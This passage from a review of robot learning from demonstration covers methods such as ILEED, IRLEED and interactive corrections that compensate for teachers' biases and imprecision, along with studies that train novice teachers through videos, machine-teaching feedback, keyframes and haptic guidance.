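Someone teaching a robot at home may not want to rank demonstrations. Brown and colleagues therefore tried assuming that later demonstrations were better, because the AI player improved as it trained. In simulated walking and running tasks, this usually worked about as well as the true ranking. It might also work with beginners who improve with practice, such as the Waterloo students. But the students also got faster, so a robot that ranked their demonstrations by date could learn that speed was part of the goal.

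This kind of mistake can get worse when the robot tries to improve on the demonstrations. If the waiter's better demonstrations also carry the cup lower, the ranking fits a preference for a level cup, a low cup, or both. A robot that seeks more reward might then drag the cup along the table. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such errors systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* and found that irrelevant features, mistakes in people's judgements and information missing from the robot's sensors all made them worse. When a robot optimised a wrongly learned reward, it tended to move into situations unlike its training data, where the learned reward was high but the true reward was low.

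A ranking can reveal a mistake that all teachers make to different degrees, such as tilting the cup by 10 to 30 degrees. If every demonstration tilts the cup by exactly 10 degrees, the ranking contains no evidence about tilt. The people doing the ranking also have to notice the mistake and object to it.

### Estimating each teacher's skill

When several people have taught the robot, a program can use the record of who gave which demonstration to estimate each person's skill, without anyone ranking the teachers. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) does this with a form of behaviour cloning called ILEED, which assumes that every teacher follows the same ideal policy with some random error.

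Each teacher has an expertise level, ρ, between 0 and 1. For a robot arm, the program predicts that a teacher's actions will centre on the same values as the ideal policy's, but with the spread divided by ρ, so a lower ρ means more scatter. It then searches for the policy and expertise levels that together make everyone's recorded actions most probable. Someone whose actions are widely scattered gets a low ρ and has less influence on the policy.

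Beliaev and colleagues tested ILEED on Mandlekar and colleagues' recordings of the nut task. The table compares ILEED's success rates with those of the cloned policy that has a short memory.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary cloning | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| 100 from adequate operators | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| 100 from experienced operators | 66.0% | 72.7% |
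| 200, half inexperienced and half experienced | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| All 300 | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED helped most when the operators had similar experience, and made no difference with the full set. This is surprising for a method meant to separate good teachers from bad ones, though each figure averages only three training runs. ILEED can also rate a person's expertise differently in different situations, for example if they are good at grasping but poor at aligning. This did not improve the results with human data.

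The method can rate a consistent teacher above one who aims correctly. Suppose two people each place a cup on a coaster many times. One aims correctly, but their placements have a standard deviation of 2 cm. The other always aims 3 cm short, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. If a program fits one shared target and a separate spread for each person, the target that makes all the placements most probable is about 2.9 cm short of the coaster, because the program treats the second person's placements as more reliable.

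Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, address this by giving each teacher a bias as well as a level of precision. Their method, IRLEED, infers an objective instead of copying actions. It assumes that teacher i acts on a distorted version of the true objective:

R_i(ξ) = (θ + b_i)·Φ(ξ)

As before, θ is the true weights and Φ(ξ) is the features of a trajectory. The bias b_i is the amount by which the teacher's weights differ from the true ones. Each teacher also has a precision β_i, which works like β in the noisily optimal model. The program looks for the values that maximise

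L(θ, b, β) = Σ_i Σ_j log P(ξ_ij | θ, b_i, β_i)

where ξ_ij is the jth demonstration by teacher i. If the robot's actions always have predictable results, each probability is proportional to exp(β_i R_i(ξ_ij)). To improve its estimate of θ, the program repeatedly moves it in the direction

Σ_i β_i (Φ̃_i − Φ̄_i)

Φ̃_i is the average of the features in teacher i's demonstrations, and Φ̄_i is the average the current model predicts for that teacher. If teachers keep the cup more level than the model predicts, the program raises the weight for levelness, and precise teachers influence that weight more. The program adjusts each teacher's bias and precision in a similar way.

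Beliaev and Pedarsani also show why treating everyone as a single ideal teacher works badly. Under their model, a policy that matches the features of the combined demonstrations earns only as much true reward as the average teacher. In a grid world with five simulated teachers, IRLEED improved on this standard approach by 30.3% on average.

The researchers then used IRLEED to train a simulated spacecraft to land, with demonstrators that were both biased and imprecise. Its policies scored 1.28 times as high as the best demonstrator, while the same learning method without skill estimates scored 0.68 times as high. With good demonstrators, the estimates made almost no difference. In two Atari games, the researchers combined an AI expert's demonstrations with recordings of human players. IRLEED scored 17% higher on average than the version without skill estimates, and 41% higher than ILEED. The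 researchers did not test IRLEED on a robot arm.

The demonstrations alone can't determine how much of a teacher's behaviour is bias, because the formula depends only on the sum θ + b_i, multiplied by β_i. Suppose the correct weight for keeping a cup level is 4, and three equally precise waiters act as if it were 3, 4 and 5. A true weight of 4 with biases of −1, 0 and 1 fits their behaviour, but so does a true weight of 0 with biases of 3, 4 and 5. The more general form of IRLEED penalises large biases, which rules out explanations like the second. If it penalises the squared biases, the best estimate of the true weight is the waiters' average, 4.

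Now suppose the robot's wrist is stiff, so all three waiters tilt the cup more and act as if the weight were 1, 2 and 3. The average is 2, so the program treats their shared difficulty as a real preference. Adding more waiters with the same difficulty would only reinforce the mistake. In the grid world, the simulated teachers' biases were random and equally likely to go either way, so they tended to cancel out, but people who guide the same arm may well have some of the same difficulties. Beliaev and Pedarsani do not guarantee that IRLEED will recover a better objective than standard methods. Such a guarantee is unlikely, given the general result that biases can't be separated from objectives by observing behaviour.

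### Correcting the robot after a demonstration

A person can also watch the robot perform and correct what it has learned. Mészáros, Franzese and Kober (2022), in *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations*, used such corrections to teach a robot arm to pick up an object without stopping. People find this motion hard to demonstrate by hand because they have to move the arm, turn the gripper and close it at the right moment. They tend to go slowly and stop at the object to avoid knocking it over.

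The robot learns from the demonstration how far to move next from any given position. As it repeats the movement, the person uses a gamepad to change its path, its speed or the opening of the gripper. The controller sends the arm towards the point

x + γ(x)Δx(x) − α∇Σ(x)

Here x is the gripper's current position and Δx is the next step learned from the demonstration. The factor γ starts at 1, and the person can raise it to make the arm go faster at that point. Σ is the robot's uncertainty, which grows as the arm moves away from the demonstrated path, so the last term pulls the arm back. The program also applies each correction to nearby points on the path, in proportion to how closely related they are, so the person doesn't have to correct every point separately.

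In the researchers' own tests, the robot succeeded in 95% of attempts with the pull back towards the demonstration and 45% without it. But the pull also keeps the robot close to the original path, so the person has to deliberately correct any detour in that path.

Ten people aged 23 to 28 tried the system after half an hour of practice. They had up to ten minutes to teach the robot to finish the movement in 4 seconds or less. In one trial, they demonstrated the movement at a comfortable speed and could adjust γ. In the other, they demonstrated it quickly and corrected the steps directly. The table shows averages for those who finished the task.

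| | Comfortable demonstration | Fast demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length of demonstration | 13.0 s | 8.6 s |
| Rounds of correction | 19.4 | 9.1 |
| Training time | 5.4 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Robot's final time | 3.4 s | 2.8 s |

Everyone taught the robot to pick up and place the object from a comfortable demonstration, although one person missed the 4-second limit. One person failed to teach the task from a fast demonstration. The fastest demonstration took 3.9 seconds and most took more than 5, so corrections let people teach a movement they could hardly have shown by hand. People could also compensate for problems they didn't know about, such as the gripper taking 0.56 to 1.54 seconds to close after a command. They could see that it was closing late and tell it to start earlier.

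The method relies on the person noticing what is wrong and knowing how to fix it. People can easily see a slow movement or a late grip, but not a bad elbow posture that hasn't caused a collision yet. They also couldn't change the gripper's orientation after the demonstration because the gamepad had too few controls, so a tilted cup would have stayed tilted.

Mészáros and colleagues chose a gamepad because pushing a fast-moving arm can be dangerous, and because the robot can't easily tell a deliberate push from an accidental one. The gamepad avoids the unintended changes from handling the arm, but people can no longer correct the robot by touch.

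### Combining different kinds of feedback

Someone who can't level the cup by hand may still be able to say which of two robot movements they prefer. Mehta and Losey combine demonstrations, physical corrections and such preferences in one learning method. The advantage is that people may make different mistakes in each.

Suppose a robot is deciding whether a waiter wants the cup level or tilted, and starts with even odds. The waiter gives five demonstrations, all tilted because the arm is stiff. If the two ways of carrying the cup differ by one point under each objective, the noisily optimal model with β = 1 multiplies the odds in favour of tilting by 2.7 each time. After all five, the odds are 148 to 1.

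The robot then performs the task once with the cup level and once with it tilted, and the waiter prefers the level one. If the program treats this answer as only as reliable as a demonstration, the waiter has to give it five times to bring the odds back to even. If the program uses β = 5 for preferences, one answer brings the odds back to even, and a second makes them 148 to 1 in favour of a level cup. The engineer therefore has to know that people are better at judging movements than at making them. If the waiter can't see the tilt from where they are standing, the same high β will make the program give too much weight to a careless answer.

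More feedback doesn't correct a shared mistake if people make it in every kind of feedback they give. Waiters who all believe that a full cup should be carried low will demonstrate low paths, push the robot's arm down and prefer the lower of two movements. The robot can't learn that a higher path would spill less unless it can measure spills itself.

Robots that combine people's corrections with reinforcement learning, like the one in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, can use a reward to drop a habit that all their teachers share. But if whoever defines the reward shares the teachers' mistaken idea of the task, trial and error will only make the robot better at the wrong thing.

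## Can people be helped to teach robots better?

The methods in the previous section try to compensate for the teacher's mistakes. Researchers have also tried to prevent mistakes by training people before they teach, giving them feedback between demonstrations, and changing how the robot's arm and controls respond. People improve with practice even without help, so a study needs a comparison group that gets no help to show that the help worked.

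### Instructions for beginners

In *Teaching People How to Teach Robots*, Cakmak and Takayama (2014) left 30 people alone with a PR2 robot and asked them to program four skills. Participants moved the robot's arms by hand and gave spoken commands such as "save pose", and the robot then moved through the saved poses in order. Everyone had a one-page manual. Ten also had a step-by-step tutorial, and another ten also had a video of under four minutes of someone following the tutorial's steps. The table shows how many of the ten people in each group succeeded.

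| | Manual only | Manual and tutorial | Manual and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a bottle across a table | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Moving a bottle from a shelf to a table | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Passing a bottle from hand to hand | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Folding a towel | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Asked the experimenter for help | 8 | 4 | 1 |

People with the video programmed the first skill in 4.2 minutes on average, compared with 12.1 minutes for people with only the manual. Across all four skills, the video group spent 25 minutes programming and about six minutes on the video, which adds up to the same 31 minutes that the manual group took. The video's main benefit was therefore more successes.

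The tutorial helped less, and only two of the ten people finished it. It required them to try each command on the robot, which often misrecognized their speech.

Some participants also misunderstood the commands. One misunderstood the command that stiffens the arm, and programmed the first skill by forcing the stiff arm into position before discovering how to release it. Others said "release", which loosens the arm, when they wanted the robot to open its hand. Cakmak and Takayama later changed that command to "relax", which is easier than training every new user to avoid the mistake.

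Instructions like these explain the commands but not how to guide a heavy arm well. *Training Human Teacher to Improve Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sakr, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) reports a pilot study of three ways to learn this: trial and error, watching an expert, and holding the arm while it replays an expert's motion. The last could let a novice feel how an expert turns the elbow and wrist, which is hard to see in a video. Freeman's *Train to Train* describes a study that divided nine novices among the same three methods. With so few people, one unusually skilful novice could change which method looks best.

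### Training against a known answer

Someone can handle a robot arm well without knowing what the learning program needs. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) trained people with machine teaching, a set of methods for working out which examples would lead a learning program to a chosen result.

The robot in their study chooses its action by multiplying measurements, such as the position of its hand, by a set of numbers θ. (Here θ defines a policy rather than the weights of an objective.) The program estimates these numbers from the demonstrations, and its estimate θ̃ satisfies

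‖θ̃ − θ‖ ≤ ‖(ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹Φᵀ‖ · ‖u − ū‖

Φ contains the measurements for the situations the person demonstrated in, and λ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable. The list u contains the actions the person showed, and ū contains the ideal ones. The program chooses the situations, so the person can reduce only the last term, the gap between their actions and the ideal ones. After each demonstration, a screen shows one arrow for the person's action and another for the ideal action.

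Zhu and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm and a small real one, with 32 novices in each experiment. Everyone taught the robot two skills, moving to a point and moving to a line, then spent eight rounds on the first skill. Half saw the arrows during those rounds. Everyone then taught both skills again without arrows.

| Reduction in error for people who had seen the arrows | Simulated arm | Real arm |
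|---|---|---|
| Practised skill, with arrows | 69% | 88% |
| Practised skill, without arrows | 51% | About 76% |
| Other skill, without arrows | 50% | 77% |

The 76% is the average improvement divided by the starting error implied by the paper's other figures. People who never saw the arrows improved little or not at all. The paper's main result, a 79% improvement in teaching, is the average of the first row, which was measured while people could still see the right answer, so the other rows are better evidence of what they had learned.

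However, the other skill may not have been very different. With the real arm, the ideal movement always covered a fifth of the remaining distance, whether to the point or to the line, so an arm 10 cm away should move 2 cm. People in both groups tended to start with movements that were too large, and most of those without arrows later changed the direction but not the size. Someone who had learned to show smaller movements could therefore do better on both skills without learning anything else about robots.

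It is also unclear how long the improvement lasts, because Zhu and colleagues measured it in later phases of the same experiment. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) describes an earlier test of machine teaching, in which 32 people taught a motorised pendulum with or without guidance. The paper reports little sign that people remained better teachers once the guidance stopped.

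### Where to demonstrate next

Machine teaching of this kind requires a known correct policy. A program given only a definition of success can still offer simpler advice. Sena and Howard found that novices taught more efficiently when they could see where the robot succeeded and failed. Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2023) went further in *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?* and showed people where to start the next demonstration.

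After each demonstration, their program trains a task-parameterised mixture model and tests it from 56 starting points. It gives each point a value p, which rises if the robot's path ends far from the target, hits an obstacle or leaves the permitted area. It then calculates the entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

and highlights the point with the highest value in an augmented-reality headset. Entropy is low when p is close to either 0 or 1. Applied literally, the formula could therefore overlook a point where the robot fails as badly as possible. In simulations, the rule was still much more efficient than the one that Sena and Howard had used.

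Sakr and colleagues then asked 24 novices to teach an arm to move through a flat maze. The novices used a joystick, so the experiment tested which demonstrations they chose, not how well they handled the arm. They first gave as many demonstrations as they thought necessary, then did three rounds with guidance. In those rounds, half saw a map of the entropy, and the others saw only the best place to start. Finally, they taught the same task and a reversed version without guidance.

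Teaching efficiency, the share of the task learned per demonstration, rose by 140% with the map and 164% with the single point. On the reversed task, it was 146% and 198% higher than at the start. The robot learned about as much of the task as before, but the median number of demonstrations fell from six or seven to four.

Before training, 19 of the 24 people had planned a grid of starting points. Afterwards, they mostly used the corners of the zone. This works when the model can fill in the movements between the corners, but an obstacle in the middle might make a demonstration there necessary too. The study had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Eight people thought they had performed worse after training, and one who had cut their demonstrations from 16 to four was unsure that these covered enough of the zone.

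Schrum and colleagues have tried more personal feedback, using a program that learns each person's characteristic errors and shows them to that person. In the coffee task, such a program might show a waiter that they always stop 3 cm short of the coaster, a mistake that checks for consistency would miss. To detect it, though, the program would need some examples labelled with the cup's correct position.

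### Recording postures instead of movements

An engineer can also change what the robot records. Akgun and colleagues compared recording whole trajectories with recording keyframes, which are postures that the teacher saves one at a time. Thirty-four students with no experience of robotics or machine learning guided the seven-joint arm of a humanoid called Simon. Each student used both methods to teach the robot practical tasks, such as closing a box, and gestures, such as a salute.

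Keyframes remove hesitations as well as wobbles, because the program calculates the timing from the distance between saved postures, assuming a constant average speed. If a joint has to turn 40 degrees at 20 degrees per second, the robot takes two seconds, even if the teacher spent half a minute finding the right grip. The program also draws a smooth curve between the postures, so an accidental detour disappears unless the teacher saves a posture during it.

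Useful detours can disappear in the same way. If the waiter saves one posture at the counter and another at the table, the robot may carry the cup straight over the laptop. Many of the students forgot to save the postures needed to guide the arm around an obstacle, and added them only after seeing the robot hit something.

The table shows the results for the practical tasks. "Partial success" includes attempts that reached the goal but hit something on the way. The last two rows show results for 22 of the students, who could go back through the postures and change, add or delete them, starting either from their own demonstration or from a rough one that almost worked.

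| Teaching method | People | Success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | 34 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Keyframes | 34 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Keyframes, editing own demonstration | 22 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Keyframes, editing a rough demonstration | 22 | 14 | 6 | 2 |

Whole trajectories worked better than keyframes for practical tasks, especially with a single demonstration. Of the 20 people who gave only one demonstration, 15 succeeded. People also practised more before recording a trajectory, perhaps because they knew that every movement would count. A trajectory took 19 seconds to demonstrate, compared with 34 for a set of keyframes.

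Additional trajectories could make the robot perform worse. *Augmenting Kinesthetic Teaching with Keyframes* (Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues, 2011), an earlier report on the same experiment, explains that people's timing varied between demonstrations, so the program averaged different parts of the task together. Only one of the 14 people who gave several trajectories succeeded. Many had probably continued because their first attempt had failed, but three had already succeeded and then spoiled the result by adding more.

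Two animation experts rated gestures higher on average when people had taught them with keyframes, although the difference was significant for only one of three measures. Jerky movement can spoil a gesture such as a salute, even if the hand ends up in the right place.

Keyframes aren't suitable when speed matters, as it does with a full cup of coffee. Some people tried to slow the robot down by saving several almost identical postures. Akgun and colleagues therefore proposed combining keyframes with recorded movements. The teacher says "go here" to save a posture, or "like this" and "that's it" to mark the start and end of a recorded movement. A waiter could save a few postures for reaching the cup, then record the whole movement while carrying it. Three people taught scooping and pouring this way in a pilot test, which is too few to show how well beginners would manage.

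Editing a rough demonstration had the highest success rate, 64%, but everyone did this last, so practice probably helped. The students tended to stay close to whichever demonstration they started from. This is useful if the starting movement suits them, but it could lead them to accept a manufacturer's way of doing the task.

### Keeping the arm out of bad postures

A person can position the gripper well and still leave the elbow in a bad posture. Hulin, Preusche and colleagues (2011), in *Haptic and Visual Training of System Behavior*, tested whether pictures could teach people to avoid singularities. They asked 60 people to build with virtual Lego by guiding a virtual arm, with a real arm as the controller. The direct route between the bricks led to a singularity.

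One group had no help, another saw arrows beside the joints, and two groups saw a transparent robot showing how to move the elbow. One of those two groups could also move the elbow with a switch. When everyone did a new task without the visual aids, only the group that had used the switch stayed further from singularities than the group that had no help. Seeing the right elbow position may not help people much if they can't practise reaching it. But no group had the switch without the visual aids, so the switch alone might have been enough.

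In a second experiment, people learned to set how stiffly the robot pressed on a spring. Those who could touch the robot during training later did better than those who had only watched, even though they were no longer touching it. This suggests that beginners can learn some properties of a robot more easily by feel.

The arm can also push back when a teacher moves it towards a singularity. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Dynamic Force Guidance Framework for Performance-Optimized Kinesthetic Teaching*, describe an arm that does this. Their program measures σ, how well the arm can move its hand in its weakest direction. When σ falls below a threshold σ₀, the program makes the arm heavier and more resistant in that direction by a factor of

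1 + (ζ − 1)((σ₀ − σ)/σ₀)²

ζ is 100 if the person is moving towards the singularity and 15 if they are moving away. When σ is half of σ₀, the arm is about 26 times as resistant on the way in, but only 4.5 times on the way out. The robot also adds a force of its own, up to 15 newtons, towards postures from which it can move more easily.

Ten people each guided a six-joint arm along a rail that passed close to a singularity. They did this three times in each of three modes, and the robot then replayed all 90 recordings.

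| | Ordinary guidance | Extra resistance | Resistance and active force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of path | 420 mm | 436 mm | 445 mm |
| Replay time | 7.66 s | 7.00 s | 6.87 s |
| Highest force from the person | 4.8 N | 8.8 N | 7.0 N |

With both kinds of help, the replay was 10% faster than with ordinary guidance, although the path was 6% longer. The robot has to slow down near a singularity because its joints reach their speed limits, which the researchers had set to a tenth of the usual maximum. On two other paths that led directly to a singularity, the arm stopped with ordinary guidance, ending the demonstration.

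The active force made the work easier than resistance alone, but people still had to push harder than with an ordinary arm. Li and colleagues did not ask them how it felt. The force also moved the arm away from the intended path, which may not matter when moving boxes but would matter when applying glue along a seam. This force could mislead a robot that infers objectives. If the arm pushed the waiter's hand upwards to avoid a bad posture, the program might infer that the waiter wanted the cup higher. The program would have to record the arm's push and allow for it.

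Other controllers aim to make the arm easier to move in any direction. Tuma and colleagues designed theirs to suit the way people control their own movements. In a test with 16 people, it reduced physical effort, and the participants preferred it. This should help with long sessions and with fast movements, which are hard to demonstrate with an arm that merely floats.

### What a remote operator sees

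Help that makes demonstrating easier doesn't always produce a better policy. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) found this in a study of teleoperation, *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*. Eighteen novices controlled a simulated five-fingered robot hand by moving their own hand in front of a sensor, and each tried 100 times to put a mug in a box.

Six people saw the hand's real shape, which could hide the mug. The others saw only points at its fingertips and joints, with either all the points highlighted or just those on the thumb and index finger. The highlighted points became brighter near the mug. Four experts did the task with the real shape for comparison.

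The researchers then trained diffusion policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each condition. One type of policy received a three-dimensional image of the scene and the position of the robot's joints. The other received the points on the hand and two points on the mug. The last two columns show how often each policy put the mug in the box within 400 steps.

| What the operator saw | Successful demonstrations | Policy using the scene | Policy using the points |
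|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand | 320 of 600 | 48% | 56% |
| All points highlighted | 352 of 600 | 54% | 54% |
| Thumb and index finger highlighted | 441 of 600 | 46% | 57% |
| Real hand, experts | 360 of 400 | 62% | 70% |

Highlighting the thumb and index finger gave the most successful novice demonstrations and the lowest mental demand. A policy that used the scene performed slightly worse when trained on these demonstrations than on those from the other novices. When the policy used the points instead, these demonstrations gave results equal to or slightly better than the best of the others. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that designers should consider what the operator sees and what the policy observes together when choosing each. If an operator relies on a cue that the policy never receives, movements that made sense to the operator can look inconsistent in the policy's training data.

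The evidence is tentative because each group had only six novices, and they varied widely in skill. The two policies also processed their inputs differently, so the points may not be the only reason for the change. A person guiding an arm by hand sees the real arm and can't remove it from view. They may still rely on cues that the robot's cameras miss, so giving them a better view could have similarly mixed effects.

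### Whose idea of the task?

Guidance depends on someone deciding what good teaching is. Before the program used by Sakr and colleagues can suggest a demonstration, an engineer has to define the area the robot should cover and what counts as success. If the definition covers only reaching the table without a collision, a path over the laptop will count as a success. A waiter who avoided the laptop on purpose could then learn from the feedback that the detour was unnecessary.

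The same problem affects the scores in these studies. Zhu and colleagues measured how closely the robot's policy matched numbers they had chosen. A person who taught the robot to approach the target somewhat faster would have scored worse, even if the robot still reached it. Researchers can tell people in a laboratory which movement to teach, but a user at home may have a good reason to want a different one.

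Help can leave more room for preference if it explains the robot instead of the task. Cakmak and Takayama's video used skills such as waving to show people how to save a pose and open the robot's hand. It didn't show them how to fold a towel, and participants found different ways to do that. Some had the robot grasp the towel in the middle and others by the edge, and some laid it over the edge of the table. A force that steers the arm away from a singularity could also leave room for preference, as long as the user can overrule it when the path matters.

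Training also takes time that people may not want to spend. In the maze study, three guided rounds required about 12 demonstrations and later saved two or three per task. At that rate, someone would have to teach the robot four to six more tasks to save as many demonstrations as the training took. The training could be worthwhile in a factory that reprograms its robots every week. A person who wants a robot to carry coffee at home may only teach it one or two tasks, and would probably benefit more from a short video and an arm that is easy to move.
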